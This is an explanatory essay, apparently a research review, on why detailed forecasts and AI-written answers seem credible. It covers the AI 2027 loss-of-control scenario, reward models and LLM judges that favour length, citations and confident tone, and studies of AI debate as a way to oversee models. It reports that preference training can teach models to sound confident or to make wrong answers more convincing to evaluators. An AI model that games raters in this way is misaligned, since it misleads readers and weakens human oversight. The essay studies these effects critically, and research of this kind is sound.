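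The same post shows how a story can seem realistic scene by scene and still be unlikely as a whole. Its author called *AI 2027* one of the most realistic scenarios they had read, and thought most scenes followed sensibly from the ones before. But they counted three or four places where the story introduces science-fiction technology, and would have put one major development decades later. As in the bus forecast, the story's overall probability depends on every step, including the few that a reader doubts.

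### Whether the story does the persuading

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argues that the scenario persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting. He says it reads like a thriller but has the graphs and citations of a scientific report. Where a reader might expect an explanation of how a new system works, the story sometimes moves to politics, such as the President seeing an early version of the system in a briefing. Marcus also complains that the scenario gives no probabilities for other possible futures, and he compares it to the Linda problem.

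His description of the writing is fair, but it doesn't show what readers believed. Website visits don't measure how strongly readers believed the story, and some may have found the appendices more convincing. Researchers could test the charge by giving one group the story and another a plain list of the same events, with the same supporting research, and asking both how likely the events are.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that readers took the date more seriously than the authors did. On the AI Futures Project blog, a reader wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had told everyone there was a year left, "maybe two". Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and replied that the group had always given a range of dates. He said his own median (the date by which he thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened) was 2028, and he recalled that his co-author Eli Lifland's was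 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that many other people associated the group with high confidence in 2027. A story has to give its events some date, and readers can easily mistake that date for a confident prediction.

Marcus also tries to show how unlikely the story is. He supposes that it needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, and treats them as independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 1 in 26 billion.

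Marcus offers these numbers as an illustration and calls them generous. But the steps of a coherent story are not independent. If the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 1% chance, roughly 270 million times Marcus's figure. The 80% is no better supported than his 5%, so neither calculation is a good estimate. They show only how much the answer depends on how the steps are connected.

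One of the steps Marcus doubted was that AI would greatly help with AI research by the end of 2025. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. Someone using his method today would have to raise the probability of that step from 5% to nearly 100%, which would make the rest of the story about 20 times as likely.

### The model behind the date

The appendices and computer code published with *AI 2027* are detail in support. They include a forecast of when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version of this forecast starts from the estimate that models in early 2025 had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 15 minutes. It then estimates how quickly that task length would double.

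They gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Using their central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the time needed for an endless series of doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, models can do tasks of any length within 45 months, including tasks that would take a person a million years. The date would be the same even if models started out able to do only tasks lasting a billionth of a second.

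A computational physicist who went through the code made this criticism in 2025. The physicist also found that a growth curve the group had shown to the public did not come from its model. The write-up of the group's preferred version of the forecast included a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skill, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead.

The authors paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several errors and unclear passages. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland was already working on a revised model, which made his median about two years later, at 2030 in the version he preferred.

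These flaws do not show that the forecast was wrong. The critic drew six curves that arguably fit the past data. Some reached superhuman coding within about a year, and one never reached it, so the data allowed a much wider range of dates than the story suggests. Detail makes errors easier to find, but only for people with the time and skill to examine it. Even the critique was almost as long as the write-up it criticized, so few of the readers who believed the date because of the appendices could have checked them.

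### The story, its outcome and its steps

A reader who wants to know how far to believe a scenario should estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, of the whole story, and of its outcome by any route. Suppose a reader of *AI 2027* in 2025 made these estimates (the numbers are invented):

- Superhuman coders have a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.
- If they do, AI has a 40% chance of far surpassing people at research soon afterward.
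- If that happens, people have a 30% chance of losing control of it.
- If all of that happens, the smaller details have a 10% chance of being right, such as a Chinese rival being two months behind.
- People have a further 6% chance of losing control of AI in some other way or at a later date.

| What the reader is judging | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole story, with its smaller details | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.24% |
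| The three main steps, on schedule | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 2.4% |
| Loss of control by any route | 2.4% + 6% | 8.4% |

On these numbers, loss of control is 35 times as likely as the story. A reader who gives the story an 8.4% chance believes it far too much, but one who gives loss of control only a 0.24% chance because the story is very unlikely makes an equally large mistake in the other direction. Marcus comes close to the second mistake when he multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one path and concludes that the chance of its final outcome is practically zero. The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version of an event, so they had no such comparison. Estimating each step separately can introduce errors, but it at least shows which steps the conclusion depends on.

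Another approach is to write several scenarios and treat none of them as a prediction. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. Officials can then check how a policy would fare in each. The five can overlap, and the office expects the real future to include elements of all of them. The AI Futures Project also recommends policies that would work in many plausible futures, and says this is partly why it writes more than one scenario.

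### Scoring a detailed forecast

Once the date of a forecast has passed, someone can score it. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, which Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, use to grade forecasts of yes-or-no events:

score = (forecast − outcome)².

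The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She cannot change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by being honest.

This works only if the grader holds the forecaster to the whole claim. The five-step bus forecast was 59% likely. Suppose any fare increase was 85% likely, and fares then went up by 10 cents instead of 25. The detailed forecast was wrong, but a lenient grader might count it as right because fares did go up. The table shows what a forecaster can expect from each way of grading.

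| Probability stated for the five-step forecast | Expected score if every detail must be right | Expected score if only the increase must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 85% | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The forecaster scores best by stating 59% under strict grading and 85% under lenient grading, but 85% is far too high for the forecast she actually wrote. The extra details don't lower her score, and they make her look better informed.

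A fair grader can still reward accurate detail by scoring it separately. The grader could ask whether fares will rise, then whether the rise will be 25 cents, and ignore the second question if fares don't rise. If fares rose by some other amount, a forecaster who had predicted 25 cents would keep the credit for predicting a rise, but would score worse on the second question than someone who had confidently predicted 10 cents.

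Scores on different questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. Anyone can invent a very detailed story, give it a 1% chance, and get an almost perfect score of 0.0001 when it doesn't happen. To allow for this, Karvetski and colleagues compare each forecast with the median of recent forecasts on the same question.

Most of *AI 2027* cannot be graded with a scoring rule because it does not assign probabilities to its events. Counting how many of the events have happened would reward authors for padding a scenario with safe predictions. It would also give a mistake about a committee the same weight as a mistake about the step on which everything else depends.

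### Reading the reasons for a forecast

People who read a forecast often don't know the forecaster's past scores, so they may judge it by the reasons given. Karvetski and colleagues studied 5,190 explanations that human forecasters wrote for their forecasts in the last season of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ended in 2015. Other forecasters had rated how useful each explanation was without seeing the forecast probability.

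Longer explanations got much better ratings. The square root of an explanation's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its rating, but −0.03 with accuracy. Ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, although it was the strongest sign of a poor forecast in an analysis of all the features together.

Single forecasts are hard to judge, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Even a measure that Karvetski and colleagues built from 60 patterns of reasoning reached a correlation of only 0.23. In a more recent study of 42,809 explanations, human ratings did slightly better than that measure, with a correlation of 0.19. The length of one explanation is almost no guide to whether that forecast is good. Across a whole season, however, forecasters who wrote more tended to have better results, with an average correlation of 0.30,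 though these results also reflected how many questions they had answered. This supports the view that detail can be evidence about its source, but that evidence may disappear when a model writes the explanation.

There is less evidence on how a model's reasons change people's forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some people got an assistant designed to give careful advice, others got one designed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen, and a control group got a weaker model that did not offer numerical predictions. Both stronger assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

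The overconfident assistant was surprisingly helpful. One unusual question affected the results, and without it the careful assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The published version of *AI-augmented predictions* calls for further research on how robust the pattern is. The assistants offered both predictions and discussion, so the study cannot show whether the predictions, the discussion, or both helped. It does show that a flawed adviser can improve people's forecasts, which is a reason not to assume that people are always mistaken when they change their minds after reading a model's reasons.

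A study of common-sense questions had less favorable results. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people read an argument by GPT-4o and then rate how plausible an answer was, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). The arguments added no evidence about the situation and only described circumstances in which the answer would make sense. For example, a dropped glass is unlikely to bounce, but it might if it lands on a trampoline. Similarly, a detailed scenario often describes conditions under which an unlikely event would happen.

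Adding an argument raised the average plausibility rating of wrong answers by about 0.46 points. It lowered the rating of right answers by 0.35 points, perhaps because readers wondered why anyone would need to defend something obvious. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.85 points to 1.04, so people separated them less well. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, so some of the change may reflect differences between the groups. The ratings also measured plausibility rather than probability, and the answers were not forecasts.

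If model-written reasons strongly influenced forecasters, their predictions might also have moved toward the models' after ChatGPT appeared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this shift in 179 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all open both before and after the launch. The crowd's predictions moved toward the models', but they also moved toward what eventually happened. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the crowd.

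This is weak evidence that they had no effect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. Its later predictions also came from soon after February 1, 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters could have come to rely on it. The crowd on Metaculus was far more accurate than the models Spiro tested, so its members had less reason to defer to the models than most people would.

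Spiro's other main result is that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to make the same mistakes. On 568 questions, the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three also overestimated, on average, how likely events were to happen. These are older models, and newer ones may have less in common. But if newer models' errors are still this similar, three models that make the same detailed prediction are much weaker evidence than three people who reach it separately.

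## Do the people and models that grade outputs reward detail for its own sake?

In the forecasting tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, raters gave longer explanations much higher marks, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Developers use similar ratings to train language models. If raters prefer longer answers, models may learn to write them, whether or not the extra length improves the answer.

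### How a taste for length enters training

In one common form of post-training, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices, much as Hackenburg and colleagues trained one to predict persuasion. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people will choose the first answer:

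P(answer 1 chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1)).

Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the ideal result. The chance that the trained model writes a particular answer is proportional to

(its earlier chance) × e^(score / β),

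where β is the strength of the penalty.

This step can turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a long answer or a short one, the two are equally accurate, and raters choose the long one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the long answer 0.20 higher. If β is 0.1, the trained model will write the long answer 88% of the time.

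According to Lamparth and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models gave longer answers higher scores and that models trained on those scores became wordier. In 2024, a new version of AlpacaEval, an automated test of chatbots, adjusted its results for answer length. The same year, Wen and colleagues reported that training on human ratings could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators. This is more worrying than padding, which mostly wastes readers' time, because it leads them to believe wrong answers more than they should.

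### What people choose

People seem to have only a modest preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. *SciArena* (2025), a website where people compare answers based on scientific papers, estimated the effect of length on votes at 0.141 in log odds. This means that if two equally good answers differed by one unit on the length scale, the longer one would win about 54% of the votes. *SciArena* gives 0.25 (about 56%) for Chatbot Arena, a general website of the same kind, and 0.33 (about 58%) for Search Arena, which compares models that search the web.

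Such votes don't show that anyone made a mistake, because a longer answer may cover more of the question, and people can prefer an answer without believing it more.

Citations provide a better test, because an irrelevant source gives no reason to believe a claim. *Search Arena* (2025) found that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. This looks much more like rewarding detail for its own sake. But users of SciArena clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that people judging answers to research questions liked a variety of sources but preferred fewer citations in total. They marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Perhaps people who know a subject are more likely to notice bad citations, just as neuroscience experts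 were not impressed by irrelevant statements about the brain. Even these judges favored longer answers, though, which had an advantage of 21.4 percentage points.

### What reward models learn from it

Reward models can exaggerate people's preferences or even reverse them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that one feature, such as length or jargon, was stronger and the rest stayed as similar as possible. It then compared the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose models with the majority choice of three people for each pair. The models disagreed with the people 39.4% of the time. On average, the five features tested correlated positively with a reward model's choices (0.36) but slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12).

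One of the five features was vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. On this feature, reward models and people picked different answers more than half the time, and the models picked the vague version more often than people did. A vague answer contains less real detail, so these reward models were not simply rewarding detail. They may have been rewarding how broad an answer seemed.

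Some newer reward models penalize length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school math problems, one right and one wrong. The right answer was either about 170 words, similar in length to the wrong one, or padded to about 480. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually picked the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, picked the wrong answer more often when the right one was padded.

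All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When a right answer began that way, the graders' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a model on these scores would reward it for sounding sure even when it was guessing.

Penalizing length can make a model's answers less reliable. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell by 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

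Lamparth and colleagues explain that length and confidence are both loosely connected with quality in people's ratings, so a model that can no longer raise its score by writing longer answers may raise it by sounding more confident. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that shorter answers alone may not solve the problem. A brief, confident wrong answer could mislead readers more than a long, hesitant one. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none had enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

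### Adjusting leaderboards for style

Public leaderboards rank models by people's votes, so a taste for length can also affect which model comes first. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, responded with a method called *style control*. The website, now called Arena, describes it as treating the difference in length almost like another competitor with its own score. In simplified form,

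log odds that A beats B = (A's strength − B's strength) + γ × (difference in length).

The method estimates γ and the strengths together from all the votes, then ranks models by strength alone. It includes similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, its answers are two units longer, and γ is 0.25. The log odds of a win are 0.41, and the extra length adds 0.50 (0.25 × 2) to them. If the answers were equally long, the model would be expected to win only about 48% of the votes.

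This kind of adjustment has since spread. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends it to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

These adjustments reduce the reward for padding. But if longer answers often contain more useful information, the adjustments also take away credit for that information. They can't correct for false details either, since voters may not know which details are false.

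### Models as judges of length and detail

Developers often have language models compare answers because it is much cheaper than paying people. Model judges have favored longer answers from the start. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested judges on 23 answers lengthened with repetitive lists that didn't improve them. It concluded that all the judges could be misled, though GPT-4 was misled much less often than the others.

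Model judges still tend to prefer longer outputs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. The extra words may have added something useful, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) lengthened 50 answers without adding any facts, and three judges still tended to prefer the longer versions. The same judges preferred a complete answer to a shortened one at least 88% of the time, so they were responding to content as well as length.

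*OffsetBias* (2024) describes a separate bias toward specific details, called *concreteness bias*, which is a tendency to find an answer more credible because it contains things like numbers, citations and technical terms. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, using pairs of answers that people had already compared. They had a model remove specific details from the answer people preferred and add some to the other, then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong. They tested length in a similar way.

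| Judge | Correct choices lost to length | Correct choices lost to specific details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 45.5% |
| Auto-J 13B, trained specially for judging | 73.8% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama version), a reward model | 15.5% | 7.9% |

The stronger general-purpose models were rarely misled by specific details, and all of them had more trouble with length. Some of their changed judgments were probably random, since Claude switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times across all twelve biases in the study. The corresponding counts for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 1,087 and 118. The test may have been too easy for strong judges. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the people, which would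 have removed many pairs that could mislead a model of that quality.

### Whether a model judge can stand in for people

Researchers can't assume that a model judge will correctly predict which answer people will choose. The three general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested differed from people most on length and vagueness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which model judges favored longer answers more than people did. Researchers can first test a judge on cases in which people preferred the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such cases from Arena votes, selecting those in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting.

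Agreement with people doesn't show that a model judge can tell whether an answer deserves belief, because the judge could match people perfectly by favoring irrelevant citations as they do. A judge's choice between two answers also doesn't show how strongly a reader would believe either one, so researchers still have to measure that by asking readers.

### Conjunction tests on models

Models also estimate probabilities, so researchers can test them for the same error that people make about Linda. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested whether five models followed the conjunction rule, and whether their estimates moved steadily in one direction as the evidence grew stronger in four steps. The table shows how often each model got the order wrong in English.

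| Model | Broke the conjunction rule | Moved the wrong way as evidence grew stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

The models did far better on the conjunction rule than most people do on the Linda problem. But the 50 conjunction items seem to form only ten sets, so a rate of 5% or 10% may be only one or two mistakes. The models did much worse when the evidence got stronger, given that random estimates would go the wrong way about half the time. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training teaches models to follow a one-step rule more easily than to stay consistent over several steps. If the evidence got only slightly stronger at each step, random variation between answers could also explain some of the reversals.

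Another possibility is that models have seen many conjunction problems before. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses between set options and returns probabilities instead of text. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times, but it got an edited version wrong all 500 times, giving the wrong answer an average probability of over 97%.

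Asking one question 500 times shows how consistent Jev is, but not how it would do on other questions. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more problems and asked Jev each one 500 times. Jev's answers were wrong 54% of the time. It was always right on eleven problems and always wrong on nine. Its accuracy was 52% when the shorter statement came first and 40% when the detailed one did. On two problems, reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

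The Linda problem and its answer appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned the answer without learning to apply the rule. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that their results don't prove this, and the edited problem may have been harder for some other reason. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, provide stronger evidence that memory can interfere with reasoning. They made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle asks whether a group of chameleons can all become the same color if any two of different colors both turn the third color when they meet. They can't if they start as 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, but they can if there are 15 purple and 15 yellow, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

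Leading models of early 2025 did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions. They did better when the easy puzzle was about soccer fans instead of chameleons, so they were able to follow the reasoning when the wording did not resemble the famous puzzle.

But familiarity doesn't explain all the progress. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger models from 2023 and 2024 gave more rational answers than smaller ones to classic questions about beliefs. The larger models were also better at predicting the next numbers in a series, where a memorized answer would not help. Still, a test of whether a model overrates detailed claims should use new ones, such as forecasts about bus fares in a particular city.

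### Comparing a claim with its detailed version

Researchers can test forecasts for consistency before anyone knows the outcome. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed several such tests, including whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. In *OptimismBench*, GPT-5.4's estimates for success and failure added up to about 110% on average.

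*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a test for pairs of forecasts in which one event implies the other, so the first should not be rated more probable than the second. A researcher could ask a model about a 25-cent fare increase and about any fare increase, then compare the answers. The questions should be in separate conversations because a model given both might connect them, as people sometimes do.

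Suppose the model gives a 40% probability to a 25-cent fare increase and a 30% probability to any fare increase. If it would bet at those odds, someone could sell it a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if fares rise by 25 cents, and buy from it a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if fares rise at all.

| What happens | Profit from the two tickets |
|---|---|
| Fares rise by 25 cents | $0.10, because the two payments cancel out |
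| Fares rise by another amount | $1.10 |
| Fares don't rise | $0.10 |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) used this idea to test models' forecasts about the stock market. If the guaranteed profit is zero, the model's probabilities are consistent. The paper found that models differed more in consistency than in accuracy, so a test of accuracy alone would miss much of the difference between them.

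A model can pass these tests and still overrate a detailed claim. If it gives a 58% chance that fares will rise by exactly 25 cents and a 60% chance that they will rise at all, it obeys the conjunction rule, but its estimates imply a 97% chance that the increase will be exactly 25 cents if fares rise. A researcher could catch this by also asking the model how likely a 25-cent increase would be if fares rose.

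None of these tests covers supporting detail. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favorable sentence to a scenario, for instance that a student had answered several practice questions correctly, two models raised their estimates of success by 13 to 15 percentage points. To judge whether that increase is too large, researchers would need to know how often such students pass.

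## Which ways of asking correct for detail?

A person who gets a single detailed forecast from a chatbot can then ask for sources, for the case against the forecast, or for the chance of the main event, such as a fare increase, without the other details. People make fewer conjunction errors when they count cases, estimate the parts first or think about a bet, but psychologists found this with short problems they had written themselves. Most of the remedies tested on text from models change what a reader sees beside an answer rather than what the reader asks.

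### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of links to sources. They told 308 people in the United States that a model called Theta had answered eight difficult factual questions. The researchers had actually prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

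| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people accept more of both. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

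Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. Careful people may have been more likely both to click and to answer correctly, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Links made people more confident in their final answers, even on the questions where the model had misled most of them.

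The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Other links may not, and Search Arena users favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. A reader who asks for sources therefore needs to open at least one, preferably the source for the step that the conclusion depends on.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. The contradictions arose by chance, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

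Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for readers, but they did not test this. Highlighting would do little against a false story that is internally consistent, which is the kind most likely to mislead.

### The case for the other side

A model can also write out the opposing case. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Eighty people judged claims that had been written to be hard to check. One group read the model's verdict and explanation. Another read an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false. A third read ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. The table shows how often people judged correctly when the model's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict and when it reached the wrong one.

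| What people saw | One-sided explanation right | One-sided explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |

Arguments for both sides prevented many mistakes when the model was wrong and caused others when it was right. Which format is better therefore depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *p*, the two formats lead to equally many correct judgments when

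0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) = 0.73*p* + 0.56(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.6. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, so on these figures the one-sided explanation was better overall, by about 6 percentage points. For a model that is right 95% of the time, always arguing both sides would do more harm than good, unless readers of its arguments behaved very differently.

Showing both sides only when the model is unsure of its answer might work better. This is a proposal, though Si and colleagues suggest something similar for source passages. Their groups had only 16 people each, so the break-even point of 60% is rough. The Wikipedia paragraphs worked about as well as the two-sided arguments, but people took two and a half minutes per claim with them, compared with one minute with the one-sided explanation.

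### Two models before a judge

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other before a judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

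In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged claims such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical masks. In each of 896 sessions, they gave a first answer, exchanged three rounds of messages with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and answered again.

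Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). The advantage of debate was clear for people with mainstream views, but for skeptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The single adviser failed even though it was more persuasive when it was right. It won over 62 of the 83 people it could correct (75%) and 71 of the 140 it could mislead (51%). It misled more people than it corrected because more had started with the right answer.

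Debate also made people's confidence ratings more accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Someone who rated every answer 50% likely to be right would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing a single adviser.

In the newest experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and, for comparison, a single adviser. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from the single adviser.

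The gain from debate was statistically significant but less impressive than that suggests. People chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. Those who read a debate started about 10 points lower than those who heard one adviser and finished about 9 points higher. With roughly a hundred people in each group, that final difference could be due to chance.

Judgments made with high confidence after a debate were more likely to be correct. Across the experiments in which people judged the subject they had read about, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were a little over a quarter of the total. Combining several people's votes also helped, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other before giving a final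 answer brought no further improvement.

Debate was less reliable when a model was the judge. In tests without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. A developer who wants to replace human judges with cheaper models can't assume that debate will make them more accurate.

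In these comparisons, a single adviser looks worse than an ordinary chatbot would, because researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. If a chatbot is right about nine questions in ten, a person who simply believes it will be right about nine in ten, far more than the judges in either study. Debate is more useful when the model's own answer is less reliable, or when someone may have told it to promote one side.

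Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changing how one side presented its case, such as by making it longer or more technical, moved verdicts about 9 points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to show which changes mattered. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

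A debate needs two opposing answers, and a long scenario does not provide them. If two models debated the whole five-step bus forecast, one could win by disputing the date of the board meeting, and the judge would learn little about whether fares will rise. It might be better to debate first whether fares will rise and then, separately, by how much, but this is also a proposal.

### Judging a scenario step by step

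A scenario needs a format that separates the story from its outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a city will lose its night buses, in six steps, and a reader gives each step an 85% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38.

This is only part of the chance that the night buses will end, because they could also end in some other way. To find the full chance, the reader can ask how likely each step is to be the first to fail, and how likely the buses would be to end anyway. The first step fails 15% of the time, the second fails after the first succeeds 0.85 × 15% = 12.8% of the time, and so on. The figures in the third column are invented.

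| Step | Chance that it is the first to fail | Chance that the night buses end anyway | Added to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transit authority reports a shortfall | 15.0% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Its staff propose ending the night buses | 12.8% | 10% | 1.3 points |
| The board holds a hearing in May | 10.8% | 80% | 8.7 points |
| The board approves the cut in June | 9.2% | 50% | 4.6 points |
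| The mayor does not block it | 7.8% | 10% | 0.8 points |
| The last night bus runs in August | 6.7% | 80% | 5.3 points |

The other routes add about 22 points, so the night buses have a 60% chance of ending. About 19 of those 22 points come from the three steps with dates. If the hearing takes place in June instead of May, the story is wrong, but the buses are almost as likely to end. The other three steps matter much more, because without a shortfall, a proposal or the mayor's consent, the buses will probably keep running.

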